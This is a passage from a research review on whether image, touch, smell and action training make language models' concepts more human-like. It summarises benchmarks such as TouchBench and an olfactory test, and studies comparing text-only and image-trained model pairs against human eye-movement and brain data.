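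Wijntjes and Zhao (2025), in *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, gave 18 people and GPT-4o an odd-one-out task with 32 pictures of the same shape in different materials. GPT-4o's choices agreed with the human ones on 47% of triplets, compared with 33% expected by chance. Unlike people, it grouped the colourless materials together and placed translucent materials far apart. GPT-4o relied too much on colour even though it saw the pictures, whereas text-only models relied on it too little in the THINGS task. Wijntjes and Zhao suggest that people judge materials partly with a view to handling them, for which colour is irrelevant, although the participants in this study only looked at the materials.

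Other studies compare what can be learned about materials from images and from touch. In *Robotic Perception with a Large Tactile-Vision-Language Model for Physical Property Inference* (2025), a model's estimates of roughness correlated at 0.41 with an instrument's measurements when the model used images alone, and at 0.64 when it also used a touch sensor. He, Färber and Calandra (2026), in *RCT*, had two people touch 122 materials and describe each with words from a fixed list. On average, 29% of the words that either person chose for a material were chosen by both. The same overlap between each person and a vision-language model that described the materials from photographs was only 11%. The human figure is uncertain because it comes from just two people, but the photographs evidently left out much of what they felt.

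### Two bottles that look the same

Some properties leave no trace in a picture. Take two identical opaque half-litre bottles, one full of water and one empty. The plastic weighs about 25 grams and the water 500. To lift a bottle between thumb and fingers, a person has to squeeze hard enough for friction on the two sides to support its weight:

2μN ≥ mg

Here N is the force of the squeeze on each side, μ is the friction coefficient between skin and plastic, m is the bottle's mass and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. If μ is 0.5, the empty bottle needs a squeeze of about 0.25 newtons and the full one about 5.1, which is 21 times as much. A person lifting the bottles feels the difference at once. Photographs of the two bottles are identical, so no model can tell from them which bottle is full, whatever its size and training.

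*TouchBench* (Zeng, Kou and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on cases like this. Five participants handled everyday objects while wearing a head-mounted camera and a right-hand glove with 132 channels for pressure and five for finger bending. The researchers cut the recordings into 900 clips covering 11 tasks, such as squeezing a ball or screwing on a cap. They wrote one question about each clip and 4,102 questions comparing two clips, such as which of two pillows is softer.

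They also labelled each question by whether the answer was visible to the camera. For example, the level of liquid is visible in a transparent bottle but not in an opaque one, and a texture is visible until a hand covers it. A model that does well on the visible versions but fails on the hidden ones can probably interpret the question but lacks the information to answer it.

The researchers supplied that information by summarising each glove recording in 34 numbers, including peak pressure, contact area and vibration strength, and writing these into the prompt as text. The table shows the percentage of two-clip comparisons answered correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The untrained figures are averages for InternVL3, Qwen3.5, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. The fine-tuned figures are for Qwen3.5, trained further on four participants' clips and tested on the fifth's.

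| Model received | Untrained, visible | Untrained, hidden | Fine-tuned, visible | Fine-tuned, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 66.4 | 49.8 | 99.5 | 67.4 |
| Touch text | 57.4 | 68.7 | 56.7 | 69.4 |
| Video and touch text | 69.7 | 62.9 | 97.6 | 73.1 |

Without fine-tuning, the models could only guess at hidden properties from video. Their answers often depended on the order of the clips. When the researchers swapped the two clips, each model chose the same clip again less than half the time. Adding the touch text raised the average score to 62.9%, but the models scored even higher with the touch text alone. Zeng and colleagues could not identify why the video lowered their scores.

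Fine-tuning raised the video-only score to 67.4%, although the videos still did not show the properties directly. The model had probably learned indirect clues, such as the thickness of a bundle of stretched elastic bands. Touch therefore added only 5.7 points after fine-tuning, compared with 13.1 before. The gain after fine-tuning ranged from 0 to 12 points, depending on which participant's clips the researchers held back for testing.

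Touch helped most where an object pushes back against the hand. After fine-tuning, it raised accuracy by 29.8 points for how hard a ball was inflated, 17.0 for the filling of a pillow and 16.1 for the liquid in a bottle. It did not help with a phone's vibration, which was too fast for the glove to record. On hidden materials it lowered accuracy from 87.5% to 45.8%, though that test had only 24 pairs.

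These results concern particular objects, not the kinds of object that a concept space represents. A model that cannot identify which of two opaque bottles is full may still represent full bottles as heavier. People watching the same videos might do no better. When the researchers checked pairs of amber bottles themselves, they could not tell from the frames which was fuller. TouchBench therefore shows what a camera does not capture, but a low score is not evidence that a model's concept of a bottle differs from a person's.

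### Touch supplied as words

The results from the touch text are more informative about concepts. When the camera could not show a bottle's contents, the four untrained models averaged about 50% from video and 86% from the touch text alone. The text listed pressures and contact areas but not which bottle was full, so the models had to know how such figures relate to fullness. They probably learned this from writing about weight and grip, since none had trained on data from the glove.

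The touch text, like the hex codes in the colour experiments, gives a model numbers for something it cannot sense. The results support the view that language can carry sensory information if someone measures it first. Hex codes are common on web pages, but hardly anybody writes down the peak pressure on each fingertip when lifting a bottle, so a larger text-only model would not get such figures from ordinary writing.

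Turning touch into words also loses information. The 34 numbers describe force well but fine texture badly, so the failures on texture may come from the glove or the summary. The numbers also had no fixed scale. The touch text helped models decide which of two balls was firmer, but did not reliably help them judge whether a single ball was firm. After fine-tuning, the text raised accuracy on single-clip questions about hidden properties from 63.3% to 66.5%, which could be chance. A person knows what counts as firm from having squeezed many balls. Comparing two clips doesn't require that standard, so success at comparison does not show that a model has a human-like scale of firmness.

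### Models trained on touch

Researchers can also train a language model on touch directly. Many use a sensor in which a camera behind a soft gel pad films how the gel deforms against an object. For *Universal Visuo-Tactile Video Understanding for Embodied Interaction*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2025) pressed, rotated and slid three kinds of touch sensor on 100 objects. They used the recordings to train VTV-LLM, which is based on the text-only Qwen2.5. People had rated each object's hardness, elasticity, friction and surface relief on a three-level scale.

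On questions about new objects, the seven-billion-parameter version of VTV-LLM averaged 60.4%, compared with 29.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the general models. For hardness alone, the scores were 73.9% and 36.2%, and random guessing among the three levels would give about 33%. The comparison favors VTV-LLM because pictures of deformed gel were familiar to it and probably unfamiliar to the others. Still, its scores show that a language model can learn to name properties it receives only through touch.

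Hu, Hershcovich and Seifi (2025), in *HapticLLaMA*, trained a model to describe vibrations of the kind phones and game controllers produce. Its captions scored 59.98 out of 100 on METEOR, a measure of how closely they matched captions written by people who had felt the vibrations. GPT-4.5 scored 28.20 without receiving any vibration, so plausible guesses can score nearly half as high. Two people also rated captions for 20 vibrations on a scale from 1 to 7, and over 61% of the ratings were above 3.5, a threshold slightly below the middle of the scale. The model handles only vibration, not force or temperature.

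High scores on touch benchmarks can also come from overlap between training and test data. RA-Touch outperformed earlier systems on the TVL benchmark, but He, Färber and Calandra found that, in the larger of its two parts, every press of the sensor in the test set also appeared in the training set, usually one frame away. In their own dataset, a model matched touch readings to the right descriptions 80.0% of the time when training and test data shared presses. Accuracy fell to 62.3% with new presses on familiar materials and to 20.4% with new materials. If the model had learned what roughness feels like, it should have handled new rough materials better.

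VTV-LLM and HapticLLaMA learned to produce people's labels and descriptions, and their scores measure how well they do so. A model could label hardness correctly and still judge the similarity of materials quite differently from people, for example by giving hardness much more weight than warmth. Testing for this requires judgements of how similar things feel.

### Textiles judged by hand

In *TouchAI*, Zhong, Gatti and colleagues (2024) collected such judgements for textiles. Forty people put their hands into a black box that hid two of 20 fabrics and described aloud how one felt compared with the other. Given the identity of one fabric, the system had up to five guesses at the other. It used an OpenAI model to turn text into vectors, added the vector for the person's description to the vector for the known fabric, and guessed the fabric whose vector was nearest to the sum.

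It succeeded in 18 of 80 rounds (22.5%), no better than random guessing, which would succeed in 23.7%. It identified silk satin in all four of that fabric's rounds and never identified denim. However, adding vectors is a crude way to interpret a phrase such as "slightly smoother but thicker", so a model might contain information about how the fabrics feel and still fail at this game.

The similarity ratings avoid that problem. After each wrong guess, participants rated how similar the guessed fabric felt to the right one. The ratings covered 137 pairs and correlated at 0.44 with the similarities between the model's vectors. On average, 30% of a fabric's three nearest neighbours were the same for people and the model, against about 16% by chance. The vectors came from descriptions of each fabric's fibre, manufacture and uses, and the model tended to place fabrics of related fibres together.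 People rated silk satin and a light viscose as feeling most alike, though silk comes from silkworms and viscose from wood pulp.

Zhong and colleagues think the gap arises because people seldom write about how fabrics feel. In a collection of Wikipedia articles, colour words made up 0.15% of the text and words from the fabrics' names only 0.0033%. This is weak evidence, because a count of words such as "denim" does not measure how often people write "soft" or "scratchy". The study also tested only one way of describing the fabrics and no vision-language model. Giving the same fabric names to a matched pair of models, one trained with images and one without, and comparing both with the 137 ratings would show whether image training brings a model closer to human judgements of touch.

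### What a motor dimension contains

What people learn from touching an object depends on how they move. Lyu, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *TouchThinker* that pressing an object mainly reveals its hardness, while sliding across it reveals friction. People therefore learn how things feel while learning how to handle them, and their concepts may contain dimensions for action as well as sensation.

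A motor dimension could record which part of the body an action uses, as the Lancaster ratings do. It could also record the type of grip or the effort. A person picks up a strawberry with the fingertips and a hammer with the whole hand. A strawberry is close to an egg in effort, because both break if squeezed too hard, even though only one is a fruit.

Video shows the body part and often the grip, but it shows effort only indirectly. A hand tightening a cap looks much the same on a gentle turn as on a hard one. In TouchBench, when the untrained models judged which of two caps was tighter, they were right about 54% of the time from video and 77% from the touch text. Intention can also be hard to see. Someone who lifts a glass may be about to drink from it or clear the table, and the first second of video can look the same in both cases. If a caption names the purpose, the model learns it from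 the words.

### Models trained to act

Robot training data supply some of what video lacks, because they record the commands that produced each movement. A vision-language-action model starts as a vision-language model and learns to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. It might therefore learn more about "push" or "grasp" than it could from images alone.

The training does not ensure this, however. *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) points out that developers of such models generally assume predicting a movement accurately also preserves its connection with the words that describe it. A tap and a push can follow almost the same path, so a model could confuse them with only a small error in position. In many of these systems, language mainly specifies the robot's goal, and the model's representations of words come largely from its earlier training on text and images.

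Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, avoided that inheritance by training an agent that learned its word representations from scratch. The agent moved around a simple simulated room and learned to imitate a program that carried out instructions such as "pick up the blue key". The researchers compared the agent's vectors for 108 instructions with those of language and vision-language models. On a measure based on the 15 nearest neighbours, the agent scored 0.70 to 0.73 against Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and the vision-language model BLIP, close to the language models' scores against one another. Its match with CLIP, another vision-language model, was clearly weaker, so image training did not consistently bring a model closer to the agent.

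Milano and Nolfi conclude that language, vision and action lead to partly shared structures. However, the instructions make agreement fairly easy, because each combines one of six verb phrases with one of six colours and one of three objects. Any model that separates verbs, colours and objects will have much of the same structure. The agent also has no hand, and "pick up" is just one of its six commands, so it never chooses a grip or lifts a weight. Its concept of picking up therefore lacks the same motor properties that are missing from text and video.

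The study compares models only with one another. No known study tests whether robot training makes a model's concepts of action verbs or graspable objects more human-like. The grasping ratings that Xu and colleagues used could provide some of the human data for such a test. Researchers could give the same words to a vision-language model and to the robot model built from it. If robot training supplies motor knowledge, any gain in human-likeness should be larger for grip and effort than for colour.

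## Smell and taste

Smell and taste are a hard case for image training because images carry almost no chemical information. For example, the molecule carvone has two mirror-image forms, one smelling of spearmint and the other of caraway, and a photograph of a bottle of carvone cannot show which form is inside.

Smell and taste are also hard to learn from text. Most languages lack a dedicated vocabulary for smells, as Kurfalı, Herman and colleagues note in *Investigating the relation between Semantic Space and Olfactory Perceptions using Language Models*. English has a few such words, like "musty" and "fragrant", but speakers mostly name a smell by its source, such as lemon or petrol. In experiments, Western participants name only 30–50% of smells correctly.

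However, the perfume and food industries publish expert descriptions of thousands of molecules, for example that cis-3-hexenol smells of cut grass and beta-ionone of violets. A model that has read both descriptions can treat the molecules as smelling different because it has learned a lot about grass and violets from other text, as in the zebra argument. This only works for molecules that someone has described, but it may be how large models match people's ratings of words for smell and taste without having either sense.

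Images might help indirectly, through associations between the senses. People associate sweetness with pink and round shapes, and sourness with yellow. A language model gave similar answers, which Noema's *Why AI Needs A Sense Of Smell* attributes to its training text. Pictures of sweets and lemons could teach a model the colours, but it would still have to learn from words which of them is sour.

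### What language models know about smells

*Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (Makri, Minsky and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 model configurations from six developers on 1,010 questions. Some configurations differed only in the limit on how long the model could reason. The table shows the best score on each of the eight tasks when the questions identified molecules by name.

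| Task | Questions | Guessing | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this molecule smell at all? | 175 | 50% | 92.0% |
| Which of four descriptions fits it best? | 175 | 25% | 80.0% |
| Which of two molecules smells stronger? | 175 | 50% | 74.9% |
| Which of two smells more pleasant? | 175 | 50% | 74.9% |
| Which of 138 descriptions apply? | 100 | – | 42.2% |
| How similar are two mixtures, on four levels? | 100 | 25% | 35.0% |
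| Which smell receptors does the molecule activate? | 80 | – | 52.8% |
| Which of four foods or drinks contains these molecules? | 30 | 25% | 80.0% |

The two tasks without a guessing rate can have several right answers, so their scores are F1 scores:

F1 = 2*c* / (*m* + *t*)

*c* is the number of right answers the model gave, *m* is the total number of answers it gave, and *t* is the number of possible right answers. If four descriptions apply and a model lists four, two of them right, it scores 2 × 2 / (4 + 4) = 50%.

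Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average over the eight tasks, 64.4%, and Llama 3.3 70B the lowest, 52.7%. Guessing on the six single-answer tasks would contribute 28 points to a model's average, so the best model knew a good deal about smell but was far from reliable. Across the models, descriptions such as "floral", "fruity" and "sulfurous" were the easiest to assign correctly, while "spicy", "fresh" and "tropical" were nearly impossible.

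The benchmark's results show no clear benefit from image training, though it was not designed to measure this. DeepSeek Reasoner, which takes only text, averaged up to 58.5%, close to the 59.7% of the image-trained Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek Reasoner also had the best score on mixtures and tied for the best on pleasantness. The models differ in many other ways, and a difference of a few points on 100 questions could be due to chance.

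### Names and molecular structure

Each question had two versions, one with the molecules' names and one with their SMILES strings, which represent a molecule's atoms and bonds as a line of text (ethanol is CCO). The benchmark used a type of SMILES that also distinguishes mirror-image molecules, so the strings for the two carvones can differ by a single @ sign.

All 21 configurations did better with names than with SMILES, by about 7 percentage points on average. The gap was largest for Llama 3.3 70B (52.7% with names, 33.8% with SMILES) and smallest for Claude Opus 4.5 (62.0% and 59.6%). Makri and colleagues conclude that the models access their knowledge of smell mainly through word associations, not by reasoning about molecular structure.

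Differences between the tasks support this. The gap was smallest for judging whether a molecule smells at all, which depends partly on its weight and how easily it evaporates. A model can estimate both from the string. The gap was among the largest for identifying a food from its molecules, where recognising their names helps. Longer reasoning raised the average by only about 2 points, as one would expect if the models mostly recalled descriptions.

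However, the gap is an imperfect measure of word association. A model may do badly with SMILES because it fails to parse the notation, even if it has learned the chemistry, or do well because it converts the string to the molecule's name and then retrieves its description. Names also contain chemical clues, since a name ending in "thiol" indicates a sulphur compound, which probably smells bad. Newly synthesised molecules with no published descriptions would be a better test of chemical inference.

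### Combining answers from several languages

Some languages have richer smell vocabularies than English, so text in different languages might contain different knowledge. Makri and colleagues therefore ran the task with 138 descriptions in 21 languages, using seven models. English gave the best results of any single language. They then counted the languages in which a model chose each description, and calculated the probability that a right description was chosen in more languages than a wrong one. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

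DeepSeek Reasoner scored 0.778 with English, German and Swedish combined and 0.828 with all 21 languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 0.864 with all the languages, and pooling the votes of all seven models raised the figure to 0.896. The languages may well complement one another, but some of the gain probably comes from having 21 votes instead of three. Asking a model each question 21 times in English would show how much.

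### Which smells are alike

The benchmark mostly tests labels and rankings. As with touch, a model can get these right without arranging smells as people do. The models judged similarity only in the mixture task, where even the best score was 10 points above guessing. They relied on how many molecules two mixtures shared. For mixtures that people found similar, the models were right about 85% of the time when the mixtures shared many molecules, but almost never when they shared few. People often find two mixtures similar even when they have no molecules in common.

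Language models match human judgements of smell better when those judgements are about words. *Representations of smells*, a 2025 paper by Kurfalı's group, compared three generations of models: older methods such as FastText, then BERT, then GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. According to Makri and colleagues, GPT-4o reproduced odour similarities well, especially those based on people's judgements of words. Such judgements may reflect what people know about the sources of the smells. Someone can rate "lemon" and "orange" as similar smells because both are citrus fruits, and a model can do the same.

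In *Odor Maps from the LLM-Derived Similarity Scores*, Harada, Aleixandre and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's ratings of odour similarity with data from people who had smelled the odours. In the 1980s, more than 100 panel members had rated how well each of 146 descriptions fitted each odour. Harada and colleagues used these ratings to calculate distances between 160 odours. GPT-4o-mini, given only the odours' names, rated the similarity of all 12,720 pairs. The two sets of values correlated at 0.33, so they shared about 11% of their variation.

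The correlation with the panel rose with model size across versions of Gemma 3 with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters. The 1-billion version takes only text, so the step to 4 billion adds image training as well as size, while the step from 4 to 12 billion changes only size.

Harada and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini rate 75 essential oils and drew a map from its answers. Lemon, sweet orange and grapefruit were close together on the map, as were rose, jasmine and ylang-ylang, and the woody oils formed a third group. This is weaker evidence than the correlation, because a model could form these groups just from knowing what kind of plant each oil comes from, and the researchers had no human similarity ratings for the oils.

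### Guessing a smell from a description

An older user study, *Sniff AI* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), also started from real smells. It had 40 people sniff essential oils and describe them aloud without naming them. Like the fabric-guessing system in *TouchAI*, its system compared vectors from an OpenAI model, and it guessed the nearest of 20 scents. With up to three guesses, it identified the scent in 22 of 80 rounds (27.5%), compared with about 15% for random guessing without repeats. In a second task, people described how one scent differed from another, and the system succeeded in 60 of 160 rounds (37.5%) with up to five guesses, compared with about 25% for random guessing without repeats.

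The system identified lemon every time in the first task but never identified rosemary in either task. One participant described rosemary as a fresh, green plant for stews or chicken, and the system guessed eucalyptus. Its 87.5% success rate with peppermint in the second task is less impressive because it guessed peppermint so often, in 137 of its 648 guesses.

The method probably made the system look worse than the model behind it. The system's vectors for the 20 scents came from catalogue entries that gave the source plant and a registry number, not the smell. General-purpose text vectors are also poor at comparing descriptions of smells. Mascart, Tran and colleagues (2026) tested two such models in *Grounding olfactory perception in language* and found that pairs of descriptions of the same molecule were hard to distinguish from pairs describing two random molecules. *Sniff AI* mainly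 tests whether a model can attach the right label to a description, so it provides less evidence about which smells the model treats as alike.

### An electronic nose and a camera

A network can also learn directly from smells recorded by a chemical sensor. For *New York Smells*, Ozguroglu, Liang and colleagues carried an electronic nose and a camera around parks, libraries, dining halls and streets. The nose has 32 sensors made of polymers that swell as they absorb molecules, which changes their electrical resistance. For each object, they recorded ten seconds of the surrounding air and then ten seconds of air from the object. They collected 7,000 pairs of smells and images from 3,500 objects.

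They trained a smell encoder and an image encoder together, using CLIP's method with smell recordings in place of captions. When tested on recordings of objects that were not in the training data, the best version ranked the right picture in its top ten out of 933 for 29.6% of recordings, compared with 1.1% by chance. Simple classifiers identified objects from the smell encoder's output with 18.4% accuracy when the encoder had been trained on the smell-image pairs, and 12.3% when its weights were random. For materials, the accuracies were 14.0% and 7.1%.

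Some of this success may come from recognising places. Recordings from one session could appear in both the training and the test data, so the network might have matched the air of a particular library to pictures taken there. GPT-4o assigned the object and material labels from the photographs.

A test with two species of grass avoids both problems, because the grasses grew on the same lawn and the researchers knew which was which. A classifier using the image-trained encoder correctly identified 92.9% of 42 new recordings. A network trained on the raw signal without images identified only 52.4%, but one that used a standard hand-designed summary of the signal reached 85.7% without images, so images were not essential for telling the grasses apart.

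Pairing with images therefore trained the encoder to pick out useful differences in the sensor signal. The encoder did not learn which smells people find alike, because nobody judged the smells and the sensors respond to different chemicals than a human nose does. The training also did not change how any language model represents the word "grass".

*What Images Cannot Say* (Tsonis, Wang and Kalogeiton, 2026) added language to the same data. A vision-language model described the object in each photograph, its surroundings and the smells likely to be there, such as exhaust fumes in a busy street. The researchers trained a smell encoder on both the descriptions and the photographs. It ranked the right picture in its top five for 23.0% of recordings, against 20.0% for their version of the image-only method. Naming the object alone raised the score to 22.1%, so the likely smells and surroundings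 added less than a percentage point. This is only slight evidence that words supply information about smell that pictures lack.

### Learning from chemical structure

MoLFormer is a network trained to fill in hidden parts of SMILES strings. It learns from neither images nor descriptions of smells. *Can Transformers Smell Like Humans?* (Taleb, Vasco and colleagues, 2024) compared the similarity of its vectors for pairs of odours with people's ratings of how similar the odours smelled. The correlation was 0.64 for a set of 359 pairs and 0.66 for a set of 195 pairs that included mixtures. Both are about twice GPT-4o-mini's correlation from names, although the odours and the human data were different.

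The researchers also tested a network trained on experts' descriptions of the smells of about 5,000 molecules. It predicted such descriptions better than MoLFormer did (an AUROC of 0.97 against 0.90) but did not match people's ratings of smell similarity any better.

MoLFormer was much worse at predicting how strongly people would rate a smell on particular scales, such as "sweaty" or "bakery". Its average correlation was 0.20 on one dataset, where the noise ceiling was only 0.28, and 0.25 on another, where the ceiling was 0.70. Its predictions for the second dataset therefore missed most of what people agreed about.

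MoLFormer was trained on SMILES strings, which are a kind of text, so a language model could in principle learn the same structure by reading enough of them. More ordinary prose or more photographs would not necessarily help. Other networks connect molecular structure to words directly. Mascart and colleagues trained one to describe smells from molecular structure and report that it does about as well as people, though this result, too, concerns descriptions rather than similarity.

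### Taste beyond ten flavours

Marjieh and colleagues' comparison covered only ten flavours, and its highest correlation was 0.54. *TasteBench* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) used 215 plant-based meat and dairy products. At least 100 people rated each product for how similar it was to the animal product it imitates. Two image-trained models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.5, then predicted which of two products people had found more similar to the animal product. Their accuracy across 935 pairs depended on what the researchers gave them.

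| Given in the test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 58.9% | 57.2% |
| Ingredients | 60.7% | 58.8% |
| Ingredients and photograph | 65.4% | 63.0% |
| Ingredients and nutrition facts | 62.2% | 60.4% |
| All three | 62.5% | 60.3% |

Guessing would give 50%. A typical taster agreed with the rest of the panel on only 65.0% of the pairs they had tasted, and Thomas and colleagues estimated that a model could score at most about 82.5%. Adding a photograph to the ingredients raised both models' scores by more than 4 points, but it made almost no difference when the models also had the nutrition facts. The margins of error overlap, so even the larger gain is uncertain. That gain also came from showing the models photographs during the test, not from training on them.

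These judgements measure similarity to only one target at a time. They rank plant-based burgers by their similarity to beef but don't show how similar the burgers are to one another. They also reflect both texture and taste. *What can large language models do for sustainable food?* (2025) separated some of these properties in an earlier text-only test, with 28 pairs of products for sweetness and 63 for saltiness. But its prompts included nutrition facts, so a model could often answer from the amounts of sugar and salt, much as it can compare colours from hex codes.

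Thomas and colleagues also tried adding chemical knowledge. They took three networks that classify molecules as sweet, bitter, sour, umami or undefined, with accuracies from 84% to 90%, and used each separately in a larger system for ranking the foods. The best version of that system, which also used Gemini's answers, was right on about 68% of pairs whichever network it contained, so classifying single molecules more accurately did not improve predictions of which foods people find alike.

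## The same language model with and without image training

GPT-4's word ratings are more human-like than GPT-3.5's, but OpenAI changed too much between the two models for anyone to be confident that image training caused the improvement. Comparing a text-only model with an image-trained model built on a copy of it avoids most of this problem. If both read the same sentence and neither receives a picture, a difference in their responses should come from the additional training.

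Image training includes more than pictures. Alibaba trained the text-only Qwen2 on about 7 trillion tokens, then trained Qwen2-VL on a further 1.4 trillion tokens of text and images. DeepSeek-VL also had about a fifth more training than the text-only model it came from. Extra training steps change a model's weights whatever the data contain, and extra text can teach it new facts. Developers may also add instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and answer in the requested format. If only the image-trained model has this tuning, it may score higher just because its answers are in the right format.

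In 2021, Tian Yun, Chen Sun and Ellie Pavlick compared such models to test whether training on both images and text improves a model's grasp of word meanings. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) report in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* that targeted comparisons of this kind found no substantial differences overall, even on tasks thought to need grounding. Results on general language tests were mixed. FLAVA, an early vision-language model, scored about 8 points higher than its text-only base, while the later Molmo scored lower on the MMLU exam than the Qwen model it was built from.

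### Eye movements and brain activity during reading

The 2026 reading study by Wu and colleagues used eye-movement recordings and brain scans from 52 native English speakers. The participants read 148 sentences from five science and technology articles, one sentence at a time, while lying in the scanner. After exclusions, 51 people remained in the eye-movement data and 50 in the brain-scan data.

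The study compared three main pairs of models. The developers of Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL had updated all the weights of their own language models. Hugging Face built Idefics2 from another company's model, Mistral 7B, and changed the language weights only through low-rank adapters, which limit how the weights can change. None of the six models had been instruction-tuned.

A language model's attention weights record how much it draws on each earlier word when it processes a word. Wu and colleagues used these weights for 7,421 pairs of words, each from a single sentence, to predict how often a reader's eyes jumped back from the later word to the earlier one. Readers jump back to reread, for example to resolve an ambiguity. The researchers also used the weights to predict brain activity about five seconds after each jump, when the blood flow that the scanner measures should peak. They fitted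 the predictions on four articles and tested them on the fifth, repeating this so that each article was the test once.

To test whether any benefit depended on visual content, they averaged the Lancaster vision ratings of the main words in each sentence. The table compares the models in each pair, and its last three columns give the image-trained model's advantage in predicting brain activity, as a difference in correlation after Fisher's z-transformation.

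| Pair | Similarity of the two models' vectors (RSA) | Better at predicting backward eye movements | All sentences | Least visual fifth | Most visual fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 and Qwen2-VL | 0.90 | Qwen2-VL | −0.0006 | −0.0014 | +0.0030 |
| DeepSeek and DeepSeek-VL | 0.81 | DeepSeek-VL | +0.0005 | −0.0025 | +0.0022 |
| Mistral and Idefics2 | 0.95 | No reliable difference | +0.0014 | +0.0015 | +0.0014 |

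Across all sentences, the two models in each pair predicted brain activity about equally well. The researchers had set 0.01 as the largest difference they would treat as negligible, and the data ruled out a larger difference in every pair. The result also held with a stricter limit of 0.005.

In the two fully retrained pairs, the image-trained model predicted backward eye movements better, and its advantage in predicting brain activity grew as sentences became more visual, as expected under the grounding view. But even for the most visual sentences, that advantage was at most 0.003, well below the threshold under which the researchers treated differences as negligible. Differences in how visual the sentences were explained only 2.0% (Qwen2) and 2.8% (DeepSeek) of the variation in the advantage. The image-trained models did slightly worse than the text-only ones on the least visual sentences,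 so image training seems to have changed which sentences a model handles in a human-like way more than it made the model more human-like overall.

Idefics2 showed neither effect. For the visual sentences, Wu and colleagues compared the pairs directly and found a reliably stronger trend in both fully retrained pairs than in the Mistral pair. The contrast is less certain for eye movements. When they repeated that analysis with the models' word vectors instead of attention weights, the gain was 0.0016 for Qwen2, 0.0033 for DeepSeek and 0.0010 for Mistral. The Mistral gain was not reliably above zero, but the upper limit of its margin of error was 0.0029, so the true gain for Idefics2 could be as large as the gain measured for Qwen2-VL.

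The eye-movement results are also only indirect evidence about concepts. A model could predict rereading better because it links pronouns to names better, without placing "strawberry" any closer to "raspberry".

### Questions about kinds of things

Qin and colleagues tested whether image training changes a model's knowledge of categories, which comes closer to testing a concept space. They compared seven pairs of models on questions from GQA, a collection of questions about photographs, and replaced each photograph with a written description of the scene.

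If a description mentioned a dog, for example, one question might ask whether the scene contained any dogs and another whether it contained any mammals. For each question, four more asked about things that were absent, such as fruit. A model got credit only if it answered all five correctly, which would happen about 3% of the time by guessing. The full set had 148,020 questions.

The image-trained model did better in six of the seven pairs, although neither model saw a picture during the test. The exception was the pair of Vicuna and the early LLaVA-1.5. Three of the image-trained models had trained on GQA itself, but they could not simply have memorised the answers. When Qin and colleagues removed the scene descriptions, the image-trained models answered only 49% to 60% of the original questions correctly, and guessing would give 50%.

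This check does not rule out an advantage from practice with that style of question. The two largest gains were from Qwen2 to Molmo and from Qwen2.5 to Qwen2.5-VL. Instruction tuning is another possible cause of the first gain, because only Molmo had it. But both models in the second pair had instruction tuning and neither was trained on GQA, so neither explanation covers every case.

Next, the researchers asked about categories directly, with questions such as whether a cat is an animal or a vehicle. In most pairs, the two models did about equally well. Image training had also hardly changed the arrangement of the models' word vectors. The arrangement's correlation with the categories in WordNet was between 0.38 and 0.43 for every model, and never differed by more than 0.01 within a pair. The arrangements of the two models in each pair also correlated with each other at 0.95 or above.

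Qin and colleagues conclude that image training left the models' knowledge of categories largely unchanged but made them better at using it. They compared the vectors at the end of a question within Qwen2.5 and within Qwen2.5-VL. They used only questions with the answer "no", so that different answers could not explain differences between the vectors. Questions that named a true category of the object (dog and canine) were easier to separate from the others (dog and bird) in Qwen2.5-VL than in Qwen2.5. Buzeta and colleagues found something similar with lists of facts, where image training helped a model find information already in its prompt.

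The stable word vectors do not show that image training leaves the whole concept space unchanged. WordNet groups things by kind, a grouping that text-only models already learn well. It doesn't record that a strawberry and a fire engine are both red, so a model could gain an entire colour dimension without matching WordNet any more closely.

One result hints that pictures did contribute. The researchers used Qwen2.5-VL's image encoder to measure how visually similar the members of a category are in THINGS photographs. Horses look much like other equines, for instance, while the members of "animal" vary widely. Qwen2.5-VL answered more accurately when the object looked like the rest of its category. The slope of this relationship was 0.52 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.23 for the text-only Qwen2.5, and only the first was reliably above zero. However, the standard errors were 0.19 and 0.17, so the difference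 between the slopes may be due to chance. Things that look alike also tend to have similar descriptions, so text could produce part of the relationship in both models.

### Single concepts and brain activity

Brain scans support image training more strongly when people think about single concepts. In *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (2024), Anna Bavaresco and colleagues compared models with the brain activity of people who saw concept words either with a picture or in a sentence. The sentence condition matters more here because it has no picture, so any advantage for image-trained models cannot come from a picture in the test input.

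The vision-language models tended to match the brain better in both conditions. The best were VisualBERT and LXMERT, two encoders from 2019. They outperformed newer models that can generate text, so neither recency nor size explains their success. Wu and colleagues report that the vision-language models' advantage was larger with pictures, and that Idefics2 did not reliably differ from Mistral when both received only sentences. This agrees with their result for the same two language models on a different set of brain scans.

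By contrast, a 2025 study by Bavaresco and Raquel Fernández found, according to Wu and colleagues, that language-only models did as well as or better than models trained by CLIP's contrastive method, both on ratings of how people experience concepts and on brain activity for single concepts. The kind of image training may explain the disagreement. A contrastive text encoder learns mainly to tell captions apart, and CLIP's text encoders also did badly on the analogies that Gideoni and colleagues tested. Such encoders usually learn from different text than the language models they are compared with, so this comparison is weaker evidence about what images add to a given language model.

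### Concrete questions and the Llama models

*Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, 2026) reports the largest gains. It compares Meta's text-only Llama 3.1 with Llama 3.2 Vision, which Meta built from it, on 12,260 written questions from seven tests. Accuracy rose from 68.0% to 77.5% for the smaller pair of models and from 78.8% to 85.5% for the larger pair. The gain was greatest on questions with the most concrete words, such as "apple" rather than "justice".

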